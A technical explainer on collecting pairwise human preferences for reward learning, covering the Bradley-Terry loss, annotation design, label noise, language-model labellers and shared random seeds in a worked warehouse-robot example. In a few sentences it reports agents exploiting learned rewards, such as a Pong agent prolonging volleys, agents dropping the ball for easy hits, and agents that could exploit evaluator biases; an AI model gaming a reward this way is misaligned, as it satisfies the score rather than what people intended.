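# Collecting pairwise human preferences over simulated agent episodes for reward learning

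## From recorded episodes to a learned reward

Preference-based reward learning trains an agent when its goal is hard to write as a formula. People watch two recordings of the agent's behaviour and say which is better. A program learns from many such choices to give behaviour a numerical score, and the agent then trains to raise its score. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a number called a reward after each step and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In textbook problems, the environment provides the reward, as a game provides points. Most practical tasks don't come with a reward, so someone has to supply one.

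Rewards written by hand often go wrong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer can write a simple function of the robot's sensors that roughly captures the task, but the agent will often find behaviour that scores well without doing what people wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but few can show how a machine with many joints and a non-human shape should move. A person could also reward the agent as it acts, but this is impractical when a modern agent may need thousands of hours of experience.

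A learned reward avoids the last problem because people judge only a small sample and the fitted function scores the rest. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to train a simulated hopping robot to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function.

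### Why people compare and do not score

Annotators can pick the better of two recordings without an absolute scale, which they would need to mark each one out of ten. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), ratings vary substantially between participants even after careful training, and within one participant from day to day. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) attribute part of this variation to working memory, because raters have to hold the scale in mind and it shifts over time.

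The evidence favours comparison over rating, though less strongly than comparison's popularity suggests. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged computer-generated gestures both ways and agreed with one another more when they compared. Speed is a weaker argument for comparison. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed eight participants and found that comparing was not significantly faster than rating. Comparisons required about twice as much reading, although participants called them more natural and less ambiguous. Comparing videos has the same drawback, since there are two recordings to watch.

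Christiano and colleagues also used simulated labels to test whether learning a reward from comparisons works better than fitting it to total scores. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

A comparison shows which episode someone prefers but not how strongly, as *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) stresses. The strength therefore has to be inferred from the pattern of many choices.

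### One judgement, from seed to policy

The running example is invented, and its numbers serve only to make the arithmetic concrete. A simulated warehouse robot handles orders that arrive at random during a 60-second episode. Its developers have four policies, A to D. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that the robot uses to choose its actions. Each policy runs once on each of the same 40 environment streams, which gives 160 episodes. A stream is the sequence of random events that the simulator draws from a recorded seed.

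The four episodes on each stream form six pairs, giving 240 within-stream pairs in total. Annotators judge all 240 once and 120 of them a second time, for 360 judgements. Each of the six annotators makes 60 judgements at 75 seconds each, which takes 75 minutes per person and 7.5 hours in all. Labelling every possible pair among the 160 episodes would mean 12,720 pairs and about 265 hours of work. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which works with a simulated robot arm, likewise treats labelling every comparison as infeasible.

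For one judgement, the simulator uses seed 17 to generate the orders, including which items customers want and the second at which each request arrives. Policy A runs on these orders, then policy C does. Any randomness in the policies' choices comes from a separate source, so C gets the same orders however A behaved (whether both should get the same orders is discussed later). For each episode, the simulator saves a video for the annotator and a step-by-step log of states and actions for the reward model.

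A display program then puts A's episode on the left of the screen and C's on the right. Annotator 4 reads the question, watches both and answers "left". Before this answer can be used for training, software has to match "left" to A's episode and record the preference as numbers. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents a general platform for this process. One component chooses the recordings, a browser interface displays them, and a translator converts the answers into a standard code and stores them in a shared database. The code is (1, 0) when the annotator prefers the first item, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Christiano and colleagues also let people say that they could not compare two clips, and excluded those pairs from the training data.

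After the label is added to the dataset, an optimiser adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent, using the fitted score in place of a hand-written reward.

Whether the chain runs once or in a loop matters a good deal. Christiano and colleagues ran the steps concurrently, so the policy kept producing new clips while people judged them and the reward model was updated. Bewley and colleagues alternate between the steps, comparing each new episode with randomly chosen earlier ones before refitting the reward. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they gathered labels only at the start of training. In Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to indefinitely long volleys. As a policy changes, it reaches situations that no early label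 covers, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable.

A single pass can still work when the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. Yuan and colleagues collected labels from crowd workers, fitted a reward model, and used it to score an existing dataset, on which they then trained policies. In three simulated driving tasks, these policies succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 70% for policies trained with a reward the researchers had carefully built from eight factors. The learned reward did worse on simulated walking and running, averaging 69 to 73 points depending on the type of reward network, compared with 82 for the built-in reward with the same training algorithm. The warehouse study also collects its labels in one batch, so its reward model can be trusted for behaviour close to that of policies A to D, but a new policy trained hard against it would require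 new episodes and labels.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

The step from labels to scores needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone in the field uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ be the reward that the model gives to the state and action at step $t$, and let the score of an episode be the sum over its steps:

$$\hat R(e) = \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

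The probability that an annotator prefers episode 1 to episode 2 is then

$$P(e_1 \succ e_2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(e_1)}{\exp \hat R(e_1) + \exp \hat R(e_2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\hat R(e_1) - \hat R(e_2)]\right)}$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring episode 1 equal the difference between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The formula is still in common use. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents it as part of the standard framework, and *PrefMoE* (2026) also starts from it. The formula assumes that people judge episodes by summed reward. The main alternative is that they judge by regret, which is how far the decisions fall short of the best available ones.

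Suppose the current reward model gives A's episode a score of 4 and C's a score of 3. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A's episode with probability $1/(1+\exp(-1))$, or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives about 88%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. In practice an optimiser minimises the cross-entropy loss

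$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{labels}} \left[\mu \log P(e_1 \succ e_2) + (1-\mu)\log P(e_2 \succ e_1)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the annotator preferred episode 1, 0 if episode 2, and 0.5 for a tie. For the pair above, the answer "A" costs $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. The answer "C" would cost $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$, and a tie 0.81. The loss pushes on the score difference with a force of $\mu - P$, so "A" widens the gap with a force of 0.27 while "C" would narrow it with a force of 0.73. If a hundred judgements of such a pair split 73 to 27, the pushes cancel exactly at a difference of 1. This is how choices that carry no strength can still yield a scale: the strength comes from how often people agree.

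Fitting a single label on one pair would drive the two scores apart without limit. The gap stays limited because the same function has to score all the episodes and because the fitting is deliberately restrained. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights and assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. The assumption about random answers caps the predicted probability at 0.95 and lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71, so a careless click on an obvious pair has a limited effect on the fit.

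*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the model assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, that only the difference between scores matters, and that the annotator's identity has no effect. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. The warehouse data could easily do so. If annotator 2 cares most about speed and annotator 5 about near-collisions, the fitted score will be a blend that describes neither annotator's preferences.

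### Only differences count

If the scores in the example change from 4 and 3 to 104 and 103, the difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 0.73 and the loss on every label is the same. The two versions therefore can't be distinguished by collecting more comparisons, and a single score doesn't show whether the robot did well or badly. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on them, partly because the labels don't determine where the rewards are centered.

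Adding a constant to the reward of every step also leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, because two recordings of equal length gain the same amount. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best if every episode lasts equally long, but it can reverse the task if episodes can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid world in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward is shifted to plus 1 per step, the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever, although comparisons between equally long segments look the same. In the paper's own grid-world experiments, the summed-reward model performed catastrophically badly until Knox and colleagues added a fix. The warehouse doesn't have this problem because all its episodes last 60 seconds.

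Multiplying the scores, however, does change the predictions. Doubling them turns a difference of 1 into 2 and raises the prediction from 0.73 to 0.88, so the annotators' inconsistency constrains the scale. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a noiseless ordering of episodes is the same under any positive rescaling of the reward, so labels from people who never erred would not constrain the scale. Reward models fitted to two different groups of annotators therefore do not share a unit, and the less consistent group will tend to produce smaller score differences for the same behaviour.

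### What to write down for each judgement

The loss for each judgement is computed from the two recordings and the label, and Christiano and colleagues stored these as triples. The triples are enough to fit a reward model, but not to find out later why the model went wrong or to reuse the labels after the simulator has changed. A fuller record for the judgement above might look like this, with invented values.

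| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Stream seed | 17 | Regenerates the orders and shows which episodes shared them |
| Policy and checkpoint of each episode | A, step 400,000; C, step 250,000 | Separates saved versions (checkpoints) of one policy |
| Simulator version | 2.3.1 | The same seed can give different orders after an update |
| Side of each episode | A left, C right | Reveals a habit of choosing one side |
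| Annotator | 4 | Reveals differences between people |
| Question wording | "Which robot handled its orders better?" | Keeps answers to different questions apart |
| Answer | Left | Keeps "tie" distinct from "cannot compare" |
| Response time | 71 seconds | Hints at the strength of a preference, or at inattention |
| Repeat | No | Links a second label to the first |

The developers should keep the episode files as well as the seed. If a policy picks its actions partly at random, rerunning seed 17 reproduces the orders but not necessarily the robot's behaviour.

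Recording the question wording is useful even in a small study that will probably use one question throughout, because the wording can change between the pilot and the main study, and the change can affect the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed three groups of nine people the same pairs of paths but asked each group a different question. The wording shifted the answers only slightly in that experiment, and only one of the two altered questions had a statistically significant effect. Still, a team that pools labels without recording the wording used for each one can't check for such a shift.

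Response time is useful only alongside the annotator's identity. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that quick answers often signal strong preferences, but some people answer everything quickly, so their method ranks response times within one annotator or one session. On synthetic data, it matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83% of the labels. Those response times were simulated, so the result justifies logging the times but not yet planning for fewer labels. The log should also show when the video ended, because most of the 75 seconds in the warehouse is playback and the time spent deciding can't otherwise be separated from it.

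The repeat field prevents readers from counting the study's 360 judgements as 360 distinct pairs, when there are only 240. Anyone who holds back part of the data to test the reward model has to keep both labels of a repeated pair on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test will include pairs the model was trained on.

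## Three approaches to collecting preference labels

Each judgement in the warehouse study takes 75 seconds, and a third of the judgements are repeats. Some researchers would call that a waste of annotators' time, because the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues needed only three to five seconds for an average query. At four seconds each, the same 7.5 hours would yield 6,750 judgements instead of 360. Other researchers would want more control, because a label that changes with the wording of the question may not reflect a preference at all. A third group would have a language model do the labelling and people check a sample. Much of the disagreement is about whether the errors in labels are random.

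### Many quick labels, with a model of the noise

People who favour quick labels accept that many individual answers will be wrong. A reward model learns from thousands of answers at once, so random mistakes mostly cancel out, and an annotator helps more by judging new behaviour than by rechecking old answers. Quick labels are also inexpensive. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole episodes. By switching to short clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. At that price, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels needed.

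Their clips lasted one to two seconds. The two clips in a pair generally began in different situations, because the researchers did not assume they could reset the simulator to a chosen state. One robot might start upright while the other was already falling. The instructions told contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen", to judge only events they saw, and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. In an Atari game, for example, it didn't matter which agent had more lives left. If an agent had died before its clip began, contractors treated the clip as average play.

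The model accounted for the remaining errors by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The Bradley-Terry formula alone predicts that people almost never choose a much worse clip, but Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer is.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks whose real reward they knew but hid from the agent. Human annotators answered 700 queries per task. For comparison, a program supplied 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels by always choosing the clip with the higher real reward. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. Human labels were usually slightly less effective than synthetic ones, and on some tasks only half as efficient. They did better than synthetic labels on the Ant robot task, apparently because the instructions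 told contractors to prefer an upright robot, which gave the agent useful guidance as it learned. The human results come from a single training run per task, whereas the synthetic results are averages of five. On two of the eight tasks, one of the authors did the labelling.

The seven Atari games were harder. In most of them, an agent trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as one trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. It often did about as well as an agent trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suspected that the causes were labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated labels on a narrow range of behaviour. In Q\*bert, the agent never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking,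 and the agent did better than one trained on the real score.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels. On the robotics tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips, and matching the original results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Because people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, the researchers looked for the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

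To choose pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Their text doesn't name these tasks, so readers have to find them in the learning curves. The labels in this test were synthetic, so human error can't explain the result. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, went back to choosing pairs at random for their nine games because selection by disagreement brought no improvement and slowed down the reward model's updates.

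Ibarz and colleagues also compared human labels with synthetic ones. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on comparisons from either contractors or a synthetic source. In most games, the two sources gave similar results. Human labels did better only in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, but each game again had only one run with human labels.

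Careless mistakes explain only part of this. Contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, and when the researchers added mistakes at those rates to synthetic labels, the agent's performance barely fell in most games, though Montezuma's Revenge was an exception. This supports the case for quick labels, but other errors came from deliberate answers. In Pong and Breakout, contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. The wording of the instructions may have contributed, at least in Breakout, where the guidance that Christiano and colleagues had published for contractors begins with hitting the ball.

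More labels help with careless mistakes but not with deliberate ones. Suppose careful annotators would prefer warehouse policy A to policy C in 45% of comparisons. If 20% of answers are pure guesses, A wins $0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.1$, or 46%. C is still ahead, and enough labels will show it. Now suppose the same 20% of answers come from people in a hurry who always choose the faster robot, which is A's. Then A wins $0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2$, or 56%, and further labels only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

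### Each label as a measurement

Researchers who treat a label as a measurement worry mainly about systematic errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a team should find out whether its labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can fail to notice when someone swaps their answer. An annotator may answer without having a preference, form one on the spot from whatever stands out, or misunderstand the task. In each case, a single answer looks the same as a genuine preference, so the researcher has to ask again under changed conditions.

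Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. A temporal check repeats an item later, a framing check rewords it, and an order check changes the order of presentation. For each of these, an annotator's consistency is the share of repeated items that get the same answer both times:

$$C_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[r_a(x, c_1) = r_a(x, c_2)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of repeated items, $r_a(x, c)$ is annotator $a$'s answer to item $x$ under condition $c$, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers match. Someone who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeated pairs scores 0.8, while random guessing between two options gives about 0.5. The remaining check tests whether a person's answers to different items about the same value correlate. An annotator who always takes "better" to mean "faster" would pass all three repeat checks, because their answers are consistent.

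The paper's evidence concerns text and values, not robots, and consists of ratings out of 100, not comparisons. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. The researchers picked out three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

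PluriHarms also found that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistent half was more lenient as a group. Allowing for random answers would not capture this difference. The flips came from simulated panels of five annotators, a small size that is common in practice. Compared with panels drawn from the whole group, panels from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

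This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. It doesn't use repeated items. Requests on one theme can differ widely in severity, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones may look inconsistent. A flipped verdict also doesn't show which verdict was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

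They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one option is clearly better. Comparing two warehouse robots that complete very different numbers of orders is close to that case. Comparing a fast robot that nearly hits the shelves with a slow, careful one is closer to a question of values, where the warning may apply.

Supporters of quick labels can reply that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator, would account for such patterns. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these models are available, but argue that the problems need different remedies. They recommend dropping or downweighting answers that reflect no preference, and rewriting questions that people misunderstand.

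The guidelines also describe basic checks as affordable. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, and in their example, 500 extra ratings add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Checks take up a larger share of a small study's budget, because the guidelines also call for at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Each warehouse annotator makes 60 judgements, so 5% to 8% would be only three to five repeats.

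### Language models label, and people audit

Language models can produce far more labels than people can, and can produce new ones whenever the goal changes. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) used such labels to train a controller for the traffic lights at one simulated crossroads. A program described each segment in text, listing the queues, the traffic density, the number of vehicles that got through and the carbon emitted. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, assessed both segments in a pair against the stated goals and chose one or answered that it was not sure.

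The model produced about 20,000 answers per training run, which would take a person 22 hours at four seconds each. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost at 10 to 20 US cents, based on one to two million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That is only 50 to 100 tokens per answer, which seems too few for a prompt that describes two segments lane by lane. But even a cost a hundred times higher would be only $10 to $20.

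The researchers discarded the 44% of answers that were "not sure" and trained a reward model on the rest. The resulting controller did better than those trained on traffic flow or emissions alone. Only a controller whose reward combined both did better, with emissions of about 60 grams a second against 65, and the researchers had tried nine weightings to find that reward. They could also change the controller's priorities by rewriting the instructions. With equal priorities, the two roads carried almost equal traffic. When the researchers prioritized the north-south road because of its buses, its share rose to 58%, and when they asked for high throughput there because of possible emergency vehicles, it rose to 77%. A team with human annotators would have to pay for a new set of labels each time.

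Zhao and colleagues, however, report no human audit. People wrote the instructions before training and took no further part, so the evidence that the labels were good comes from the traffic figures. This works for a crossroads because flow and emissions are easy to measure, but it would not work for tasks whose reward nobody can write down, which is where preference learning is most useful.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) included an audit in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. They built a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of episodes in which language-model agents use software tools to carry out users' requests. Three language models score each episode from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and the median becomes its score. A further review covers cases where the scores tie or differ by two points or more, or where the models disagree about a critical fault. The researchers discard anything that remains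 ambiguous. They then pair a high-scoring episode with a lower-scoring one and keep the pair only if a model that compares the two directly also prefers the higher-scoring one.

Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs, about a quarter, and a third person settled their disagreements. Wang and colleagues report how often the first two agreed as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

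Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusals of unsafe requests. If each person chose each side half the time, the two agreed on about 86% and 93% of pairs, respectively.

These kappas measure the two people's agreement with each other, not with the language models. They show that people can agree on answers to the questions, but two people could agree perfectly and both reject the model's label. A team that copies the design should therefore also report how often the people's final choice matched the label. The researchers had already removed ambiguous cases, so agreement on unfiltered pairs would probably be lower.

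Wang and colleagues then used the benchmark to test how well single models pick the better episode. The best model averaged about 70% across the categories, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell sharply on long episodes, and several evaluators did worse than chance when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. The pairs were deliberately difficult, and newer models may well do better, but these results are a reason not to rely on one model as the annotator. The kind of mistake matters more than the exact score. Models often favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls or repeated a call that had just failed. An agent could learn to exploit these biases, and collecting 20,000 labels with the same biases would not correct them.

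### Where their advice differs

Few projects use only one approach. Christiano and colleagues accounted for random answers but also gave contractors detailed instructions, including a tiebreak for two robots that had moved equally far. Ibarz and colleagues added automatic labels in which the expert's clip always beat the agent's. These labels helped in three games that require a lot of exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had played poorly. Zhao and colleagues combined a language model with the Bradley-Terry model and chose pairs by disagreement, but did not report how this compared with choosing pairs at random. Even Ghafouri and colleagues allow that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on.

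The three approaches lead to different choices about the details of a study. Some of the advice below comes directly from the papers, and the rest follows from the reasoning behind each approach.

| Design question | Many quick labels | Controlled measurement | Model labels with an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should both episodes face the same random events? | Not necessarily: Christiano and colleagues let clips start from different states | Yes, so that luck can't explain the preference | Keep the task the same: Wang and colleagues fix the request and the tools within each pair |
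| Which policies should meet, and how often? | Draw pairs at random, or choose those on which reward models disagree | Set the number for each pairing in advance | Label a large pool, then select both clear and close pairs |
| What should annotators see and answer? | A clip of one or two seconds and a simple question | Enough of the episode to answer a question with tested wording | A text record with written criteria |
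| How should the team handle screen sides? | Randomise them | Balance them, and show some pairs again with the sides exchanged | Run every pair in both orders |
| Is a second label worth its cost? | Usually not: a new pair adds more | Yes, as a measure of consistency | Use several models per pair, and two people on the audited sample |
| How should the team check the labels? | Train an agent and watch what it does | Test the annotators' consistency before training | Compare a sample of labels with people's own choices |

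## Should both episodes face the same random events?

Policies A and C both handled the orders from seed 17, so neither robot had an easier minute. With separate orders, C could have lost the comparison because of a rush that A never faced. Simulation researchers call this shared design common random numbers, and they use it to compare systems with fewer runs. Its drawback in reward learning is that anything identical in both episodes drops out of the comparison, so the labels can't show how much people care about it. The choice depends on whether a team mainly wants to rank its policies or to teach a reward model what people value.

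### Running two policies on one stream

A program gets its random numbers from a generator, which turns a starting number (the seed) into a long fixed sequence. The simulator and the policy use separate generators because, if they shared one, an extra random choice by the policy would change the orders that arrive afterwards. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that seeds the agent and the environment separately instead of setting one global seed.

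*TANDEM* (2026), which compares methods for training teams of agents, has a seeding protocol that other projects could copy almost unchanged. In training, episode $e$ in parallel environment $j$ uses seed $301 + 12(e-1) + j$. The seed doesn't depend on the method, so every method trains on the same 12,000 or so worlds. The protocol reserves seeds 201 to 300 for the final test and uses another range for validation. A separate seed controls the agents' randomness, including their initial weights and choice of actions. All the methods share this seed too, so the results hold only for that one draw. The warehouse developers can avoid this limit by giving each episode its own policy seed, computed from the policy's name and the stream's number.

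Both runs also need the same starting state. The developers reset the simulator with the stream's seed and save to a file everything that can affect later events, such as the robot's position and speed, the contents of the shelves and any open orders. They then load this file before each policy runs. A common start is also relevant to whether people judge by summed reward or by regret, which a later section discusses.

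### How one seed falls out of step

Separate generators are not enough, because the robot's actions affect which random events occur. Suppose the simulator takes all the warehouse's random numbers from one sequence, which begins 0.30, 0.90, 0.15. When an order arrives, the simulator multiplies the next number by 20 to get the seconds until the following order. When the robot grips an item, the item slips if the next number is below 0.20. Policy A reaches the first item after 4 seconds and policy C after 8.

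| Time | Policy A | Policy C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Order 1 arrives; 0.30 sets order 2 for 6 s | Order 1 arrives; 0.30 sets order 2 for 6 s |
| 4 s | Grips item 1; 0.90 means no slip | Still driving |
| 6 s | Order 2 arrives; 0.15 sets order 3 for 9 s | Order 2 arrives; 0.90 sets order 3 for 24 s |
| 8 s | Driving to item 2 | Grips item 1; 0.15 means it slips |

The logs for episodes A and C both record seed 17, but A gets its third order at 9 seconds, while C has a lull in orders until 24 seconds. C also drops an item, because the random number that made A's orders arrive sooner was used in C to determine whether the grip held. An annotator comparing these episodes is therefore partly judging differences in luck that the shared seed should have removed.

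Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same fault in simulations of disease. In their example, a vaccine prevents one person's infection, so the program draws no incubation time for them. The next person's infection then depends on a different random number, although the two people never met. Each run is still a fair sample of what could happen under its own conditions, but the two runs no longer use the same random numbers for the same events. This mismatch can even make their outcomes negatively correlated, and then a shared seed gives a noisier comparison than separate seeds would.

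Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and the event's name rather than its place in a sequence. Counter-based generators can do this because their output depends only on their inputs, not on earlier calls. The wait after order 2 would come from (17, "wait", 2), and the first grip on item 1 from (17, "grip", 1, 1), however many other events had already occurred. Speed is rarely an obstacle. Buffalo and colleagues cite tests in which the counter-based generator Threefry was about 5% faster than the widely used Mersenne Twister, and Philox, another counter-based generator, was about half as fast as the Twister. Computing the names adds some time.

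Orders are simpler to match across the two episodes. The robot can't affect when customers order, so the simulator can write out the whole list before the episode starts. A separate random number generator for grips would help less, because the grip outcomes would stop matching as soon as one robot collected items in a different sequence or dropped one and tried again.

Each event's name, or key, must identify only that event. Without the attempt number in the key, an item that slipped once would slip on every retry. The key must also leave out anything the robot influences, such as the number of orders completed so far, or the two policies would get different draws for the same event. Names must also stay the same between runs. If a dropped item creates a replacement order, the new order's name should come from the original order, because a running count could differ between the two episodes.

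For some keys, the modeller also has to decide what counts as the same event. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient whose appointment is with one health worker in the first scenario and another in the second. The modeller has to decide whether the random draw for infection belongs to the appointment or to the particular patient and health worker. The same kind of choice arises when a person sometimes steps into a warehouse aisle. If the event is keyed to the aisle and the time, a robot meets the person only if it is there at that moment. If it is keyed to the robot's third trip, both robots meet someone, perhaps in different aisles.

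Keys can't align an event that happens in only one episode. If A attempts order 9 and C never gets that far, A's grip has no counterpart in C. Even matched events can have different effects, since a ten-second blockage is worse for a robot with four open orders than for one with none. Keys also don't remove randomness outside the simulator's control, such as the timing of parallel processes.

The developers can test their setup by running policy A twice with the same seeds and having the simulator draw and discard extra random numbers in the second run. This is a version of what Buffalo and colleagues call a placebo. Any difference between the recordings reveals a fault, but identical recordings don't prove that every key is right.

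### What sharing does to the variance

Suppose the developers compare policies by the number of orders completed. Write the results as

$$Y_A = \mu_A + E_A + P_A, \qquad Y_C = \mu_C + E_C + P_C$$

where $\mu$ is a policy's average, $E$ is the effect of the stream, and $P$ is the remaining variation, including the policy's own random choices. Let $E$ have variance 3 and $P$ variance 1, with all the terms independent unless the policies share a stream. The variance of the difference is

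$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_A - Y_C) = \operatorname{Var}(Y_A) + \operatorname{Var}(Y_C) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y_A, Y_C)$$

With independent streams, the covariance is 0 and the variance is $4 + 4 = 8$. With a shared stream that affects both policies equally, $E_A = E_C$, so the covariance is 3 and the variance is $8 - 6 = 2$.

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, defines the luck share as the fraction of the variance in outcomes that the environment stream explains:

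$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}}} = \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75$$

Sharing streams reduces the variance of the difference to a fraction $1 - \lambda$ of its original value, here a quarter, so a team with independent streams would need four times as many pairs for the same precision. Over the warehouse's 40 streams, the standard error of the difference between A and C is $\sqrt{8/40}$, or 0.45 orders, with independent streams and $\sqrt{2/40}$, or 0.22 orders, with shared streams.

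The variance falls from 8 to 2 only if a difficult stream hurts both policies equally. If A copes with rushes and C doesn't, the stream effects might correlate at only 0.5, which would make the covariance 1.5 and the variance 5. If C did best on exactly the streams where A did worst, the covariance would be negative and sharing streams would raise the variance above 8.

The luck share can't be read off a single run per stream, because the effect of the stream and the policy's own randomness are then mixed together. Sakib's method is to run one policy $M$ times on each of several streams and compute

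$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{env}} = \max\left(0, \frac{\text{MS}_{\text{between}} - \text{MS}_{\text{within}}}{M}\right), \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{pol}} = \text{MS}_{\text{within}}$$

Here $\text{MS}_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance among runs on the same stream, and $\text{MS}_{\text{between}}$ is $M$ times the variance of the stream averages. With eight runs on each of eight streams, the warehouse variances would make $\text{MS}_{\text{within}}$ about 1 and $\text{MS}_{\text{between}}$ about 25, so the estimated variance between streams would be $(25-1)/8 = 3$. The 64 runs take 64 minutes of simulated time and no annotators. The estimate from so few runs is rough, and because negative variance estimates are set to 0, the luck share averages about 0.03 even when the stream has no effect.

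### What studies of shared randomness found

Researchers who compare policies directly have good reason to use the same random number streams for both. Patterson and colleagues point out that a seed may give the agent a difficult starting state that affects everything afterwards. Comparing two agents within each seed removes that source of variation, so a paired test can detect differences that separate confidence intervals would miss.

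Sharma (2025) measured the gain from pairing seeds in a simulated economy of 100 households in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* A government learned to set taxes, either with or without the option of paying a universal basic income. Sharma trained and evaluated both versions on the same 22 seeds, which took 44 runs for each of three government objectives. Across seeds, the correlation between results with and without the income ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The table gives the estimated effects of adding the income when the government pursued both output and equality. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 to 1.

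| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, matched by seed | 95% interval, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to 0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per head (hundred thousands) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |
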